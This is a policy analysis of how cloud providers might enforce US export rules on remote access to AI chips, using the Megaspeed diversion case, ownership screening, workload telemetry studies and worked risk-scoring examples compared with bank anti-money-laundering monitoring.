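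The official account of Alice Huang's role doesn't match the list of directors. Department of Justice (2026), a joint statement with the Commerce Department, says US agents interviewed "CEO Alice Huang" in June 2025, about 19 months after she had left her registered post. Megaspeed says she officially left in August 2025. These statements are consistent with the list if she held a senior position without being a director, but a provider that screened only the directors would have missed her. US authorities also suspect her of being a Chinese spy, which China calls groundless. Company records could not have confirmed or dismissed that suspicion, which is a matter for intelligence agencies.

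The Commerce Department's investigation began in 2024, according to the joint statement. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, after investigators asked for sales records. US and Singaporean officials inspected the company that month, and the Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. Trade records cited by the New York Times show that Speedmatrix, a related Malaysian company, bought over $4.8 billion of AI hardware between June 2024 and February 2026. If both accounts are right, hardware kept reaching the group for months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, perhaps through other suppliers.

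On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and four other companies to the Entity List. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. The rule does not say that any diversion took place, and according to an earlier listing notice in the Federal Register, reasonable cause to believe in such a risk is enough for a listing. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

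One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to press reports. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will use all legal means to protect its rights.

Singapore's police are still investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of domestic law. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry is checking with customs whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips. The ministry says Speedmatrix did not need a permit to import chips but has needed one to re-export them since July 2025, and has never received one.

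Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. In December 2025, it said that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had confirmed there was no evidence of illegal transfers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* (2026). The American statement confirms the June 2025 inspection but does not give its outcome.

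Screening against the Entity List would not have helped for about two years after the investigation began. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that BIS added nobody to the list between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) argues that a list that stops growing loses its value because buyers keep moving to new intermediaries. The Affiliates Rule would help with part of this if it returns in January. It would restrict any foreign company at least half owned by Megaspeed or Swiftdata, including one formed next year, without BIS having to find and list it.

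### Barred buyers, lawful firms and intermediaries

The law defines barred buyers by their headquarters and parent companies, so a provider that doesn't check ownership can comply with the remote access rule only by chance.

The same check also picks out lawful firms. A Chinese carmaker's design studio in Munich that rents 64 chips for crash simulations would get points for ownership because its parent is in a listed country. So would a hospital group from Beirut, since Country Group D:5 also includes Lebanon and Iraq. If the check is meant to find undisclosed developers or attackers, staff who follow up on ownership points will mostly be reviewing companies like these.

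Such companies would have to produce shareholder records for every level of the group, and a cautious provider might turn them away to avoid the trouble. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects the remote access rule to add only about a hundred license applications a year, although many more customers will have to answer questions.

Another objection to restricting Chinese customers too tightly is strategic. Carnegie Endowment (2026), writing before the rule, suggested that Washington may have left cloud access open on purpose, to see what Chinese technology companies were doing, protect the market share of American cloud firms and keep some leverage for later. ChinaTalk, by contrast, considers the rule a landmark that could significantly constrain China's supply of compute if the Commerce Department enforces it.

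Carnegie's first reason depends on Chinese companies renting under their own names. The more a provider restricts customers that disclose a Chinese parent, the more reason they have to conceal it. A provider could respond by penalizing concealment more severely than Chinese ownership. A small customer that names its parent in Shenzhen might get a contract after answering a few questions, while one that gives a false answer would lose its account.

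That policy needs some care where a country's register is closed to the public. Many investment funds use places like the Cayman Islands for tax reasons, and a company there can't open the national register. It can, however, provide its own share register, certified by an independent agent. If the provider asks for these documents when a register is closed, and counts the closure against the customer only if they aren't supplied, lawful offshore companies can avoid a worse score.

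Resellers are a harder problem, even when their ownership records are complete and accurate. A reseller in Singapore with Singaporean owners, directors and staff might rent 2,000 H100s and sublet them to 40 customers. Every ownership check on the reseller would be reassuring, but none would cover those 40 customers. Even if the provider demands the reseller's customer records and reserves the right to audit them, it is relying on somebody else's checks.

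## What chip type and workload patterns reveal

A provider that rents 2,000 H100s to a reseller may not know who the reseller's 40 customers are, but it can observe the machines they use. These observations don't depend on company records, so the provider can make them even when a customer has a nominee director or is listed in a closed register.

### Chip type and network speed

Aggregate TPP doesn't measure how fast the chips can exchange data, which matters most for training. Developers usually train a large model on many chips at once, giving each group of chips a different part of the data. After every step the groups combine their results, and on a slow network they all have to wait.

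Suppose two customers each rent eight-chip servers totaling about 12 million TPP. One has 2,400 A100s (Nvidia chips from 2020, each with a TPP of 4,992) connected by an ordinary network. The other has 760 H100s connected by a fast one. Each customer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 4 million tokens (word fragments) per step, which takes about 6 × 30 billion × 4 million = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Both reach 40% utilization while computing, and each server must send about 120 gigabytes (GB) per step.

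| | 2,400 A100s, ordinary network | 760 H100s, fast network |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate TPP | 11,980,800 | 12,032,320 |
| Computing time per step | 2.4 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Network speed per server | 12.5 GB per second | 400 GB per second |
| Sending time per step | 9.6 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Total per step | 12.0 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

The H100 customer trains more than four times as fast as the A100 customer, with almost the same TPP. The real gap would be smaller, because developers can send data while computing and can reorganize a job to suit a slow network. The slow network hardly affects running a finished model of this size, so the A100 customer is more likely to be running models than training a large one.

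Heim and colleagues say the simplest way to classify a workload is to infer it from the hardware the customer requests. In 2024, they thought a request for tens of thousands of AI chips on a high-bandwidth network made large-scale training much more likely. A provider can also use the hardware and the length of the rental to determine whether a training run above a given size was possible.

Chip type also helps a provider interpret the TPP figure. By National Law Review's figures, a B300 has 50% more TPP than a B200. The difference appears to come from the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, which is mostly useful for running finished models. The two chips are about equally fast at the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A customer with 12 million TPP in B300s would therefore have about a third less training capacity than one with the same TPP in B200s.

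None of this proves that a customer is training a model. Companies also use fast clusters to run models too large for one server, and some scientific and graphics work needs the same chips. A customer may also have rented whatever was available. In a search for barred buyers, chip type mainly determines whether the export rule covers the rental, and it gives almost no evidence of who the customer is.

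### What a provider can observe

In their 2024 paper on cloud providers as intermediaries, Heim and colleagues describe what providers can observe without reading a customer's files. They drew on privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers.

| Type of data | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Chips reserved, hours used | Yes | Almost never |
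| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Server measurements | Chip utilization, memory traffic | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

Providers already collect most of this information to bill customers, find faults and improve their services. They would mainly need to start using it to score customers.

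Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to be recognizable by its fairly constant chip use, regular patterns of data transfer between chips, and little internet traffic. A model serving the public should look different. The retailer's shopping assistant, for example, would receive a steady flow of requests from outside and be busiest when people shop. The secret laboratory in California might run its 10,000 chips at the same rate all night.

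Kestrel Imaging is harder to classify. It says it only runs a finished model, but its records show a few long runs at full load. It could be training a new model, or a hospital could have sent it ten years of archived scans. Either job would keep the chips busy for days with little outside traffic.

For cases like this, Heim and colleagues suggest combining measurements with a declaration from the customer. The provider would first list the few hardware configurations that can train a frontier model efficiently and record how known jobs behave on them. Customers who rent one would state what they are using it for, and software would compare their answers with the measurements. Staff would follow up where the result was uncertain, so Kestrel might only have to show that the archived scans exist.

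### Experiments on classifying workloads

Researchers first tested workload classification on an easier problem than a regulator would face. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) provided about 3,430 labeled jobs from a university cluster, covering ten known neural networks. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers reached 95% accuracy in telling the networks apart. They doubted that this would carry over to commercial clouds, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. They also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if providers had to report customers to a regulator.

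Three studies come closer to what a provider would need. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used once-a-second samples of nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the readings of one power meter for a whole data center.

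All three also tested disguised work. A customer can change how a job runs so that it resembles something else, but this usually slows the job or makes the model learn less well.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 930 five-second recordings on one H200 | Simulated five-minute power readings |
| Classes | Training, not training | Training, inference, non-AI work | Mainly training, mainly inference |
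| Main result | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false-alarm rate | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of training detected at a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Unfamiliar workloads | 97.6% average accuracy | Main result is for AI models the classifier had not seen | Random variation within one simulation |
| Disguised training | 92.2% average detection for unfamiliar disguises, 43–87% for the hardest group | At least 99% for three unfamiliar disguises, 48–88% for a fourth | At least 87% detected within a day for the best disguise |

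An extra test for one telltale part of training raised Gargiulo and Kulp's weakest result to at least 98%.

Rahman and Tajdari's experiment is probably the most relevant to cloud providers. It needs no new equipment, and the classifier was at least 99.4% accurate on ordinary workloads running on a chip model it had not seen. They also consider a cloud tenant that controls only its own software, which is an easier case than an operator who can tamper with the readings. A customer that rents a bare server and installs its own operating system has more control, so the provider might not be able to trust every reading.

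Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate would still cause problems in ordinary use. About 62% of the runs they tested were training, and 97% of the runs their classifier flagged were training. If only 5% of a provider's jobs were training, the same error rates would mean that only about 63% of flagged jobs were training. They note that users can adjust the cutoff. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms, while a provider might accept missing some training in order to wrongly flag fewer customers.

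The classifier also doesn't measure the size of a job. A student adapting a small model on one chip and the California laboratory are both training, so a provider still has to look at chip-hours to tell them apart. The largest machines in the experiment had eight chips, so nobody knows how well the result carries over to jobs using thousands.

Kimpson and colleagues address large clusters, though only in simulation. Chips training together draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they exchange results, and this cycle repeats about once a second. The method looks for this cycle and can follow it as it speeds up or slows down, using a meter that takes only two readings a second.

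But other work can produce the same pattern. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk processing by a finished model, which might include processing Kestrel's archived scans. They also assume that one main job accounts for 90% of the variable power behind the meter. A cloud data center may have dozens of tenants, so a provider would probably need a separate meter for each group of servers.

### Reinforcement learning

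All these experiments treat training and inference as separate activities, but reinforcement learning combines them. A model tries a problem many times, and a program or another model scores these attempts, which are called rollouts. The developer then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and repeats the process. Generating rollouts is inference, even though the purpose is training.

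Generating rollouts can take up most of the time in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and more than 90% of each training step. In the paper's own test, the shares were 49% and 58%, with the higher share for longer answers. These are shares of time, which may differ from shares of computation. Developers generate rollouts with the same software they use to serve customers, so chip activity during rollouts is likely to resemble ordinary inference.

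If the same chips alternate between rollouts and updates, a five-second recording will often capture only inference, while a longer one could capture the whole cycle. Other developers run the two tasks on separate chips. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster of H200 servers in which a small group updates the model and a larger group generates rollouts. If 200 of the 1,000 chips in a training run did the updating, a perfect chip-by-chip classifier would label 80% of the run as inference.

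The provider might learn more by looking at the whole cluster. In the Mellum2 setup, the servers that generate answers send them to the training servers and receive new versions of the model. A public chatbot would instead exchange data with outside users. But a developer testing a finished model on a large set of questions also has little outside traffic, so to identify training, the provider would have to recognize the regular return of new model versions.

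Reinforcement learning also makes network speed a weaker signal. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, it requires fewer parameter updates between devices, which makes it easier to spread across separate machines. The servers generating rollouts occasionally need new versions of the model, but they don't have to combine their results after every step, as the servers in the A100 and H100 example do. A developer could do much of the work on a network that looks too slow for large-scale training.

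The published tests don't settle how much accuracy falls because they don't cover reinforcement learning, a major way of building reasoning models. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement-learning runs among their ordinary training jobs, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only full fine-tuning and two variants of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being reliable for governance.

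A regulator could avoid the problem by counting all chip-hours in a reinforcement-learning cluster as training. That would work if the customer declared the cluster's purpose. Otherwise, the provider would have to treat every large inference job as possible training, and would learn little from the classifier beyond what compute volume already shows.

### What the model is for

Even a perfect workload classifier would not reveal what a model is for. A company training a model to design medicines and one training a model to design toxins could use the same chips, network and software. A finished model could draw the same power writing malicious code as fixing bugs.

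Hardware measurements are therefore most useful for finding undisclosed developers. They may show that a customer is training a large model, but not whether the customer has told the authorities. Heim and colleagues suggest that before giving a customer access to enough compute for a reportable run, a provider could ask for proof that the customer had notified the government. The laboratory in California would then have to produce that proof or explain what other work it was using 10,000 H100s for.

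To learn more, a provider would need evidence about the code, the data or how people use the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how to verify that nobody is using a model to make weapons. An inspector would have to know where every copy of the model was running and confirm that each had the intended oversight. A cloud provider usually has neither kind of information, and a customer could run another copy elsewhere.

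Confidential computing might eventually help by letting a customer prove one fact about its code or data while keeping the rest secret. Heim and colleagues think this needs more technical development. Customers would also have to agree to provide the proof, or a regulator would have to require it.

### The recommender exclusion

The remote access rule already contains a test of purpose, because it excludes compute used only for commercial recommender systems. Suppose a Chinese video company rents 800 H100s in Japan and says it uses them only to choose which clips to show. The operator can confirm the number of chips, the company's line of business and perhaps the traffic from its app, but not what the chips compute.

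The three 2026 experiments offer little help in telling recommenders from language models, because none of them compared the two. They distinguish training from inference or from other computing, but companies both train and run recommenders too. Many recommenders look up entries in very large tables, so they may use memory and the network differently from language models. But some newer ones are built much like language models, which could make the difference hard to detect.

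A provider could instead check whether the customer's work stays the same. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this on a single H200 by recording the current it drew during permitted work, which was running a small language model or sitting idle. Software learned what was normal from these recordings and flagged anything else, without needing examples of training workloads.

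It flagged at least 99.9% of the recording windows that contained training, including disguised training. In a test with training hidden among permitted inference, it detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is too few to estimate a reliable rate. But if that rate held for each of 800 chips, the Japanese operator would get about 2,200 false alarms a day and would have to combine readings from many chips or ignore brief alarms.

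The recording also has to be complete and include only permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A video company changes its software often, and each major update might require a new recording. At the start, the operator would still need to inspect the software or trust the customer's word that the original recording showed only a recommender.

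Even without a reliable technical test, the declaration is useful because it gives the operator a specific claim to compare with the customer's business and later behavior. If the company says it only ranks clips but then advertises a chatbot running on the same cluster, the operator has a clear reason to investigate. A false written statement also makes it easier to end the contract. However, this part of the rule offers weak protection against a careful customer with a plausible video app.

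### Privacy and trade secrets

Workload monitoring can reveal commercial secrets even if nobody opens a customer's files. A sudden jump from 500 chips to 10,000 suggests a company has started a major training run. A drop in training and a rise in inference could mean a product launch is near. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that collecting some technical data could expose details of a customer's data.

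A cloud provider may also compete with its customers. Google, for example, rents chips to AI developers and builds its own models. A start-up that rents from a rival would have good reason to worry about a system that classified its workloads, even if the stated purpose was compliance.

Detailed measurements carry a greater risk, and can be harmful even when they leave out code and data. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals to recover a neural network's design and weights. Other researchers reconstructed users' text from signs of which parts of a model were active. These were research attacks, and no one could reproduce them with an ordinary power meter.

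Supporters of monitoring reply that a classifier can work with much coarser data. Rahman and Tajdari use nine readings, each taken once a second, and call them "content-agnostic" because they contain no model weights, training data or settings. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took 10 million readings a second, but their results changed little when they kept only one reading in 256. Kimpson and colleagues needed only two readings a second in their simulation. A regulator could therefore limit how often a provider takes readings, and the provider could keep the category the classifier assigns and delete the readings.

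Providers can also spare most customers from monitoring. Heim and colleagues suggest waiving requirements for small users, using spot checks for less risky activities, and monitoring continuously only for riskier ones. At the provider where 50 of 1,000 customers rent more than 12 million TPP, a volume floor at that level would exempt the other 950, including Kestrel. The retailer would exceed the floor, but a brief check might be enough to match its traffic with its shopping assistant.

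These limits largely address the concern that a provider could read a customer's data. They do less to protect business plans, because hourly chip counts show when a large training run starts, and a volume floor exempts only smaller customers, so those with the most valuable plans are still observed. The provider already has those counts for billing, so the remaining safeguard is to control who can use them. A regulator could require the provider to restrict workload results to a compliance team and keep them from staff who sell cloud services or develop the provider's own models.

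## How much precision the extra signals add

Checking owners takes staff time, and monitoring workloads can expose customers' business plans, so a provider should know how much precision these signals add. The best real evidence comes from banks, but an invented example is an easier place to start because every scoring design can be applied to the same customers.

### Four designs, 10,000 invented customers

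A provider has 10,000 customers. The targets are 20 barred buyers that rent chips mainly to train models.

| Volume | Customers | Targets | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 8 | 192 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
| Low | 8,800 | 2 | 8,798 |

The provider also has two signals. The first is an ownership tie, meaning a visible owner in a Country Group D:5 country, which appears in 75% of targets and 5% of other customers. The second is a training-like workload, which appears in 80% of targets and 30% of others. We assume the signals are independent within each group, so a training-like workload is as common among targets with an ownership tie as among targets without one, and likewise for other customers.

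The provider could use any of four designs:

- the volume tier flags every high-volume customer
- the fixed rule flags high-volume customers with a tie
- the score flags high-volume customers with a tie, and medium-volume customers with both signals
- the hybrid flags every high-volume customer, and medium-volume customers with both signals

Some counts below are fractions because they are averages.

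| Design | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume tier | 8 | 192 | 8 / 200 = 4.0% | 8 / 20 = 40% |
| Fixed rule | 8 × 0.75 = 6 | 192 × 0.05 = 9.6 | 6 / 15.6 = 38.5% | 6 / 20 = 30% |
| Score | 6 + (10 × 0.75 × 0.80) = 12 | 9.6 + (990 × 0.05 × 0.30) = 24.45 | 12 / 36.45 = 32.9% | 12 / 20 = 60% |
| Hybrid | 8 + 6 = 14 | 192 + 14.85 = 206.85 | 14 / 220.85 = 6.3% | 14 / 20 = 70% |

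Adding the ownership tie to the volume tier removes 95% of the false alarms but also a quarter of the targets. The score finds twice as many targets as the fixed rule, with about 21 more checks. The hybrid finds two more targets than the score but needs another 184 checks, or 92 for each extra target. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a missed target can do. A provider with staff for only 40 checks a year couldn't use the hybrid.

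### Likelihood ratios

The score does well because each signal is much more common among targets than among other customers. A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of targets that show it divided by the share of other customers that show it. The ratio is 0.75 / 0.05 = 15 for the tie and 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.7, for the workload.

A medium-volume customer's odds of being a target start at 10 to 990. If it shows both signals, multiplying by the two ratios gives odds of

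(10 / 990) × 15 × 2.67 ≈ 0.404

and its probability of being a target is 0.404 / 1.404, or 28.8%. A missing signal counts as well. A quarter of targets and 95% of other customers have no visible tie, so its absence multiplies the odds by 0.25 / 0.95, or about 0.26.

The same calculation ranks every combination of volume and signals. These are the top eight:

| Volume | Signals | Customers | Targets | Probability |
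|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Tie and training | 7.7 | 4.8 | 62.5% |
| Medium | Tie and training | 20.9 | 6.0 | 28.8% |
| High | Tie only | 7.9 | 1.2 | 15.2% |
| Medium | Tie only | 36.2 | 1.5 | 4.1% |
| High | Training only | 56.3 | 1.6 | 2.8% |
| Low | Tie and training | 133.2 | 1.2 | 0.9% |
| Medium | Training only | 284.2 | 2.0 | 0.7% |
| High | Neither | 128.1 | 0.4 | 0.3% |

The score flags only the top three rows. The hybrid also flags the 128 high-volume customers with neither signal, although customers in several rows it leaves unflagged are more likely to be targets.

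A likelihood ratio also depends on who the other customers are. Kimpson and colleagues, who simulated a data center's power meter, set three detection rules so that each wrongly flagged 1% of inference jobs. A rule that catches 96% of training at that error rate has a likelihood ratio of 96. But when they tried the rules on five other loads that weren't training, all five were classified as training. One was a model answering requests that rose and fell about once a second. Among customers with requests like that, the ratio would be about 1, so the signal wouldn't help distinguish training from inference.

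### Hidden ties and split accounts

Now suppose that half of the targets with a visible tie hide it, perhaps behind a nominee shareholder. The tie then appears in only 37.5% of targets, while its rate among other customers stays the same.

| Design | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume tier | 8 | 192 | 8 / 200 = 4.0% | 8 / 20 = 40% |
| Fixed rule | 8 × 0.375 = 3 | 9.6 | 3 / 12.6 = 23.8% | 3 / 20 = 15% |
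| Score | 3 + (10 × 0.375 × 0.80) = 6 | 24.45 | 6 / 30.45 = 19.7% | 6 / 20 = 30% |
| Hybrid | 8 + 3 = 11 | 206.85 | 11 / 217.85 = 5.0% | 11 / 20 = 55% |

The score now finds fewer targets than volume alone. It is still about five times as precise, so a provider that tracks only precision might not realize how many targets the score misses.

Much of this weakness comes from the strict cutoff. If the provider lowered the score's cutoff to include the top five rows of the ranking, it would flag about 129 customers and find 15.1 targets when nobody hides their ties. Precision would be 11.7% and recall 75.5%, both higher than the hybrid's. With half the ties hidden, the lower cutoff would find 10.75 targets, or 54%, with about 125 checks, compared with 218 for the hybrid.

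The hybrid's advantage is that it depends less on signals that targets can manipulate. If every target hid its tie and disguised its training, the longer list would catch nobody, but the hybrid would still catch the eight high-volume targets.

Targets can also hide their volume. Suppose four of the eight high-volume targets spread their work over several providers, so that each looks like a medium-volume customer here. The volume tier's recall falls from 40% to 20%. The score loses much less, because it can still catch these customers if they show both signals:

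(4 × 0.75) + (14 × 0.75 × 0.80) = 11.4 targets, or 57%

The hybrid design would find 12.4 targets, or 62%. Which design is most robust therefore depends on whether targets can more easily hide an owner or split a job.

### The effect of the base rate

The example has one target in every 500 customers. Nobody knows the true figure for cloud providers, so the next table changes only the number of targets and keeps the signals and the pattern of volumes the same.

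| Targets among 10,000 customers | Volume tier | Fixed rule | Score | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 4.0% | 38.5% | 32.9% | 6.3% |
| 200 | 40.0% | 90.9% | 86.0% | 51.2% |

Recall and the score's likelihood ratios are the same in every row, but its precision ranges from under 5% to 86%. A vendor that tested its product on a group with many known offenders could truthfully advertise 86% precision, yet 95% of the alerts would be false for a provider with two targets.

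### Two signals for one fact

The signals in the example are independent, but many real ones are not. Suppose a provider records billing country and headquarters as two separate signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 15. If every customer pays from the country where it has its headquarters, the second signal adds nothing. A medium-volume customer with both has odds of

(10 / 990) × 15 ≈ 0.15

or a 13% probability of being a target. A score that multiplies by 15 twice gets odds of 2.27 and a probability of 69%. It would then rank this customer above one with a tie and a training-like workload, whose real probability is more than twice as high.

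Billing country and headquarters won't match for every customer, so the billing country may still add a little. The right way to measure this is to look only at customers headquartered in a listed country. If 90% of the targets among them and 75% of the others also pay from such a country, the second signal has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2. The two signals then have a combined ratio of 15 × 1.2 = 18, far less than 225. A provider without enough cases to calculate this could put both facts under one ownership factor and count only the higher score.

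Real data shows similar overlaps. Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, added two kinds of information about an account's connections to a model that ranks a bank's alerts. The first was how many other accounts it and its neighbors dealt with, and the second was how close it was to accounts already known to be suspicious. With the cutoff set so that the model wrongly flagged 20% of harmless accounts, the first kind raised recall by 11.6 percentage points, the second by 13.4, and both together by only 15.5. The combined gain could not have reached the sum of 25 points because recall was already nearly 80%, but Eddin and colleagues also conclude that the two kinds of information overlap.

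Two signals can be correlated even when they measure different things. For example, Chinese-owned companies that rent chips legally might be unusually likely to train models. If 60% of tied customers who aren't targets had a training-like workload, instead of 30%, the score would flag 29.7 harmless medium-volume customers instead of 14.85. Its precision would fall from 33% to 23% (12 / 51.3).

### Measured gains in banks

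Banks' traditional systems apply fixed rules to transactions, and staff review the resulting alerts. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, a review by Jensen and Iosifidis (2022), reports that over 98% of these alerts can be false. A paper published by Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, puts the share between about 70% and 95%. According to the same paper, banks report only 2 to 10% of alerts to the authorities, and law enforcement can immediately use fewer than 10% of those reports. On these figures, at most about 1% of alerts lead to an immediately useful report.

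The most detailed measurement comes from DNB, Norway's largest bank. In *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020) trained a model on DNB transactions from April 2014 to June 2016 and tested it on 4,967 transactions from the following six months. The bank's rules had flagged 2,557 of these, and its staff had reported 147 to the authorities. The other 2,410 were a random selection of ordinary transactions.

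The rules therefore had a precision of 147 / 2,557, or 5.7%. To find 80% of the reported transactions, staff using the model would have to review about 1,008 transactions, which raises precision to about 12%. To find 95%, they would have to review about 1,565, with a precision of about 9%. Jullum and colleagues describe these results as 51% and 36% less work than reviewing a random 80% or 95% of the bank's current alerts. The larger reduction therefore means missing a fifth of the transactions that DNB reported.

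The model used background information such as nationality and industry, two months of transaction history and the outcomes of earlier alerts. The test was realistic and the gain was large. But the model learned to predict what bank staff report, and a bank rarely finds out whether a suspect is guilty. Jullum and colleagues also counted the ordinary transactions as legitimate without investigating them, so the study can't show whether the model finds laundering that the rules missed.

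Eddin and colleagues, most of whom worked for Feedzai, a company that sells software against financial crime, had about half a million alerted transfers between 400,000 accounts at an unnamed bank. Fewer than 3% of the alerted accounts were suspicious. Their model removed 80% of the false alerts and kept over 90% of the true ones. That sounds close to solving the problem, but if 3% were suspicious, the precision would be

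(0.03 × 0.90) / (0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.20) ≈ 12%

so about seven in eight of the remaining alerts would still be false.

Some of that model's best results also depended on knowing immediately which accounts were suspicious. When Eddin and colleagues assumed that investigations take a week, the gain from closeness to suspicious accounts fell from 13.4 points to 6.4 at best. Adding this signal to the counts of connected accounts no longer improved recall. Cloud investigations could easily take longer because they may involve foreign company registers, so a signal based on known offenders would often be out of date.

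Cloud providers would be rating customers, and there is less evidence on rating bank customers than on rating transactions. Jensen and Iosifidis found that studies which learn from confirmed cases use small data sets. One had labels for 288 clients of an Italian finance company. Another used 181 clients of a Mexican institution and set none aside for testing, so its results don't show how well the model would do on new clients. In *Improving client risk classification with machine learning*, Reite, Karlsen and Westgaard (2024) used a bank's data on small and medium-sized companies and report that adding accounts and credit scores dramatically improved predictions of which clients would later make suspicious transactions. This is probably the closest published support for adding more signals to a customer score, although "suspicious" again depends on a bank's own judgment.

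High precision can also come with very low recall. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) tested models on 1.43 million simulated transactions, about 1,700 of which were laundering. Its main model raised 72 alerts, 64 of them correct. A simple rule that flagged large or cross-border payments raised about 150,000 alerts and caught 525 laundering transactions.

| | Model | Simple rule |
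|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 72 | about 150,000 |
| Laundering found | 64 | 525 |
| Precision | 89% | 0.35% |
| Recall | 3.8% | 31% |

Neither result would be much use to a bank. A supplier could still quote the 89% without mentioning the 1,633 laundering transactions the model missed.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports one company's results from everyday use, after a model replaced its rules for finding money mules, people who pass on criminals' money. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to 89%, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so useful alerts rose from roughly 129 a month to 269. The paper concludes that the model finds mules that the old rules missed, which seems likely. But accounts weren't randomly assigned to the two systems, so a rise in the number of mules could explain part of the increase. We also can't tell from these figures how many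 mules both systems missed.

### Learning only from flagged customers

This last gap is common. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper on banks' experience with these models, says that precision is usually the only measure a bank can observe directly once a model is in use. The bank has to estimate recall, because nobody investigates the customers the model didn't flag.

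Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial, so the records can't show whether the decision was right. Doctors call a similar problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a test can look more or less accurate than it is when only selected patients get the definitive examination.

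The invented provider would have this problem within a year. Its score flags about 36 customers, and full checks find 12 targets among them. All 12 have an ownership tie, because the score never flags anyone without one. If the provider treats all its other customers as harmless, every target in its records will have a tie. It will conclude that customers without a tie are completely safe, although five of the 20 targets have no visible tie. It will also calculate its recall as 100% instead of 60%, because it doesn't know about the eight targets it missed.

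Using only the 36 checked customers doesn't help. The harmless ones all have ties too, so a tie would seem to have no value.

Keeping records of cleared customers solves part of the problem. When Jullum and colleagues trained the model at DNB without the alerts that staff had reviewed but not reported, the probability that it ranked a random reported transaction above a random unreported one fell from 91% to 85%. Some banks don't store these cleared cases, and a cloud provider could easily make the same mistake by deleting a customer's file once the customer has explained its activity.

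The other part requires checking customers whom the score didn't flag. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank that tested closing its lowest-scoring alerts automatically while a separate team reviewed the closed ones. That review only covers customers who had triggered a rule. The Dutch Banking Association also recommends sampling clients below the alert cutoff, but warns that the samples are usually small and that staff often review them less thoroughly than real alerts.

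In the invented example, 8 targets remain among 9,964 unflagged customers, so a small random sample would probably miss them all. The provider could sample more efficiently by checking all 184 unflagged high-volume customers, who include two of the targets, and a smaller share of the rest. It would then have to correct for the uneven sampling. If it checks one in ten customers from a group, each target it finds there counts as ten.

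This correction works only if the provider knows each customer's chance of selection. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) suggests adding randomness to a medical alert system so that the chance of getting a usable result depends only on the model's prediction and a random number. A cloud provider could do the same by having a computer randomly choose which unflagged customers to check. If staff instead chose customers who looked odd, the provider wouldn't know which customers the sample represented.

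### A trial on cloud customers

No published study appears to have tested a risk score on real cloud customers. The recent workload experiments classified computing jobs instead, and most used jobs that the researchers ran or simulated themselves.

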